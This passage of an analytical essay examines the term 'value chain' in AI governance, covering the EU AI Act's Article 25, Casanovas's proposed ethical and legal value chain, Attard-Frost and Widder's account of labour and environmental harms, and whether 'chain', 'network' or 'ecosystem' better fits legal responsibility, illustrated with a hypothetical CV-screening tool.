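The missing definition probably does little harm to Article 25, because the duties there depend on roles that the Act defines. If legislators deleted "value chain" from the heading, the Dutch firm would still be the provider of its CV tool. In EU sustainability law, by contrast, a company's duties extend as far as its chain does, so legislators had to decide where the chain ends, as they did when they defined the "chain of activities".

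China's 2023 rules on generative AI illustrate a more serious omission. Pi (2024) found in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* that the rules did not clearly distinguish the companies that develop foundation models from those that deploy them. Under such rules, the Dutch firm and the US model maker could each believe that a duty belonged to the other. A definition of "value chain" would help them only if it also separated their roles.

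However, the AI Act also uses "value chain" outside headings and recitals. Under Article 56, codes of practice for general-purpose models must take account of how systemic risks arise along the AI value chain. The safety chapter of the current code refers to cooperation with "relevant actors" along that chain. A model maker might be unsure whether these actors include a data-labelling firm whose staff could tamper with the training data. A definition would help, although official guidance could also answer the question.

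### Ethics and law as support activities

Casanovas also objects to how analysts of AI tend to place ethics and law among Porter's support activities. He thinks this reduces social, cultural and legal questions to a single dimension, the market.

The classification is weak evidence of such a bias. Porter did not use "support" to mean "less important", and he also classed technology development as support. Casanovas also notes that, after surveying the field himself, he consulted Google's Gemini chatbot when drawing up his list of AI activities. The list may reflect how people usually describe AI businesses, but it is not taken from the AI Act.

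Casanovas's objection to the margin is stronger, because Porter's method leaves out benefits that bring the firm no money. He points out that health care, education and public transport can be worth what they cost society without making a profit.

Lorente makes a similar point with a thought experiment from Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture. In it, two societies are identical except that one has Wikipedia. Both have the same gross domestic product, because Wikipedia is free and volunteers write it. This is a slight exaggeration, since national accounts include the cost of running the website, but they leave out nearly all of its benefit to readers.

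### A separate ethical and legal chain

Casanovas proposes a separate ethical and legal value chain rather than putting a price on rights and adding them to the margin. Companies and regulators would then align this chain with the economic one. He designed it for European finance, where a bank that uses AI may have to follow the AI Act, data protection law, and rules on payments and digital resilience at the same time.

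The proposal takes Porter's nine activities and asks what each requires under four headings. Three of the nine rows show how it works:

| Activity | Liability | Transparency | Accountability | Explainability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations (training the model) | Technical robustness, less bias | Technical documentation | Records of versions and test results | A faithful and robust model |
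| After-sales service | Liability for defects and harm | Disclosure after an incident | Register of complaints | Meaningful human review |
| Procurement | Chain of suppliers | Transparent contracts | Checks on suppliers | "Know your supplier" |

Casanovas would also make compliance a primary activity connected to all the others, because a company that fails to comply may be unable to sell its system. People would have to be able to review and correct the system at every stage. He wants to measure how well companies comply, but leaves the indicators and minimum scores to future research.

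Filling in one cell for the CV tool shows how hard that research could be. Suppose 500 rejected applicants ask the German retailer for a human review, and recruiters reconsider 400 of them. The score for "meaningful human review" might then be 80%, even if the recruiters spent ten seconds on each case and confirmed every ranking. Someone would have to read a sample of the cases to judge whether the reviews were meaningful, because a low count of changed results could mean either careless reviewers or a good tool.

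Another problem is that combining the scores can hide a serious failure. If the Dutch firm scored 95% in 35 of the full table's 36 cells and zero in the one for reducing bias, its average would still be 92%. Under the law, a company cannot make up for discrimination with good paperwork, so each cell would need its own minimum. Casanovas mentions thresholds but does not set any.

It is also unclear who would do the measuring outside finance. For banks, Casanovas wants the EU's financial supervisors, the AI Office and national data protection authorities to cooperate on a shared dashboard. The CV tool has no financial supervisor, so the Dutch firm would probably supply most of the figures itself, as it does in its conformity assessment.

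Most of the table would not change anyone's duties. The technical documentation in the first row is already required for high-risk systems, and testing costs the Dutch firm the same whether it counts as a primary or a support activity. A low score could still help the firm or an inspector decide what to examine.

Liability is the exception. Casanovas draws on a 2024 study for the European Parliament in which Philipp Hacker proposed sharing liability along the AI value chain. An injured person could claim from the last company in the chain, usually the one they dealt with. Companies further up could also be liable, since the last one might be insolvent or not at fault. If a court awarded the job applicant €20,000 and the retailer went bankrupt, she might recover the money from the Dutch firm or the US company.

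Such a rule would greatly improve the applicant's position. But legislators could adopt it without a theory of ethical value chains, as they already did for the injuries that the Product Liability Directive covers. The separate chain might help them notice who lacks protection, but the liability rule would provide it.

### Workers, water and minerals

*The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2024) widens the chain in another direction, by including more of the people and natural resources that AI depends on. The paper first circulated in 2023 and was published in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2025. It defines a value chain as recurring exchanges within a larger network, through which people and organisations provide resources to an AI system or receive resources from it. These resources include money, knowledge, labour, electricity, water and minerals, as well as data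 and software.

They include social and ecological context because a gain in one part of the chain can cause harm in another. Cheap labelling, for instance, lowers the price of a model but may leave the labellers poor. A company that examines only its software would miss that harm. The people involved may disagree about what counts as a benefit, so no one can judge whether the system is worthwhile by a single measure such as profit.

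To find out which ethical concerns this wider view would cover, Attard-Frost and Widder began with an existing classification that included 6 types of benefit and 30 narrower types of harm. For each concern, they listed the people and activities involved. They then searched two academic databases and Google until they had sources to illustrate every item, collecting 67 sources in total.

This method is good for showing breadth, but it cannot show how common or serious a harm is, because the researchers chose sources that described the concerns already on their list. They acknowledge that they aimed for illustration, not a complete survey.

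Some of their cases concern work. OpenAI outsourced data labelling to a company in Kenya, where many workers suffered psychological harm and were underpaid. In 2023 American screenwriters and actors went on strike, partly to stop studios from using their work or likenesses to train AI. Amazon developed and later abandoned a hiring tool that discriminated against women. The environmental cases include carbon emissions, freshwater use, mining, and electronic waste. According to *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025), most specialists study AI's natural resources and its labour separately.

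Attard-Frost and Widder recommend *ethical sourcing*, in which everyone who provides resources to an AI system or receives resources from it considers the effects on society and the environment. The Dutch firm would ask the US company about labellers' pay and electricity use as well as error rates. But it would have no more bargaining power than before, so the US company might not answer.

Even if the firm got an answer, it would have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to its own tool. Suppose that training the US model took 2 gigawatt-hours of electricity and that 1,000 firms build on it. If the total is divided equally, each firm's share is 2 megawatt-hours. If another 1,000 firms sign up, each firm's calculated footprint falls to 1 megawatt-hour, although the training used the same amount of electricity.

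Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not have to protect every value, because other laws cover wages, working conditions and pollution. This is a good reason not to put a minimum wage for labellers into Article 25. But those laws leave gaps. The due diligence directive, for instance, does not apply to a company as small as the Dutch firm.

Hardware is another gap. Attard-Frost and Widder criticised the Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act and Canada's proposed AI law for setting no requirements on it. The final Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption but does not limit it. Casanovas, citing the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, considers the environment one of the most neglected subjects in the Act.

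Attard-Frost and Widder's definition would be too wide to work as a rule for assigning duties. It could include the applicant who sends in her CV and a town that shares its water supply with the data centre. That breadth is useful for deciding whose interests to consider, but much less so for an inspector who needs to know which company must correct the CV tool.

### Chain, network or ecosystem

The word "chain" is also disputed, because it suggests a sequence of steps. Lorente argues that AI combines data, computing power and architecture (the design of the algorithms), which contribute in parallel. He replaces the chain with a "triple helix", in which the three inputs develop together and influence one another over time. This may be a better way to study the history of AI, but it does not determine which company should be responsible for a faulty product.

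A line can still describe part of a network. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes companies and components as a graph, in which a straight line is only one possible shape. One of its examples is a hiring tool: software for reading scanned documents feeds a text extractor, which feeds a predictor of candidates' quality, which feeds the finished tool. Attard-Frost and Widder likewise see value chains as fairly linear structures inside nonlinear networks.

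Loops are harder to fit into a chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes how downstream products can feed data back into upstream ones, making it hard to trace where something came from. Suppose the US company trains its next model on rankings that the Dutch firm's tool produced. The Dutch firm then becomes a supplier to its own supplier, and any age bias in its rankings could spread to other tools. Like the image of a line, the law handles this loop poorly. Article 25 requires the US company to help the Dutch firm comply, but it does not require the Dutch firm to warn the US company about the rankings.

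Some influential organisations are outside the value chain. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that public tests of AI models are neither a product moving downstream nor an activity inside one firm. Developers, customers, investors and regulators all use the scores, and developers may then improve whatever the tests measure. If a popular ranking of recruitment tools ignored age bias, the Dutch firm might ignore it too. The organisation that produced the ranking would supply nothing to the firm, so the rule on written agreements would not cover that organisation.

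Dave and colleagues simulated such a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. Keeping test questions and scoring weights private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few. The researchers built part of the mismatch between scores and satisfaction into the simulation, so they present the result as a hypothesis, not a prediction. The simulation illustrates why they prefer the term "ecosystem", which includes organisations that influence a product without supplying any of it.

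| Term | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value chain | What each activity adds and who gains | Loops, and benefits without a price |
| Supply chain | Who provides what to whom | Who gains, and who has power |
| Network | Loops and shared suppliers | Where an inspector should start |
| Ecosystem | Evaluators, investors and other outsiders | Who is responsible |

"Supply chain" would describe Article 25 more accurately than "value chain". *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) distinguishes supply chain analysis, which follows technical resources, from analysis of how companies divide value and labour. A heading with "supply chain" would no longer suggest the second subject, but Article 25 does not deal with it anyway.

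"Ecosystem" seems a worse word than "chain" for a rule about responsibility. Nobody is in charge of a natural ecosystem, so a company could use the word to present its own decisions as things that simply happened. "Chain" at least draws attention to separate contributors. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder worried that debates about regulation often treat AI as the work of one company, and wanted regulators to examine components as well as finished systems.

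A loose term can also help people work together. Casanovas complains about the missing definition, but he hopes that his ethical and legal chain will become a common language for the many laws that apply to finance. A bank could keep one list of the companies behind its credit-scoring system and use it for the AI Act, data protection and digital resilience. It would still have to record which law covers which company, because a complete list for one law may leave out companies relevant to another.
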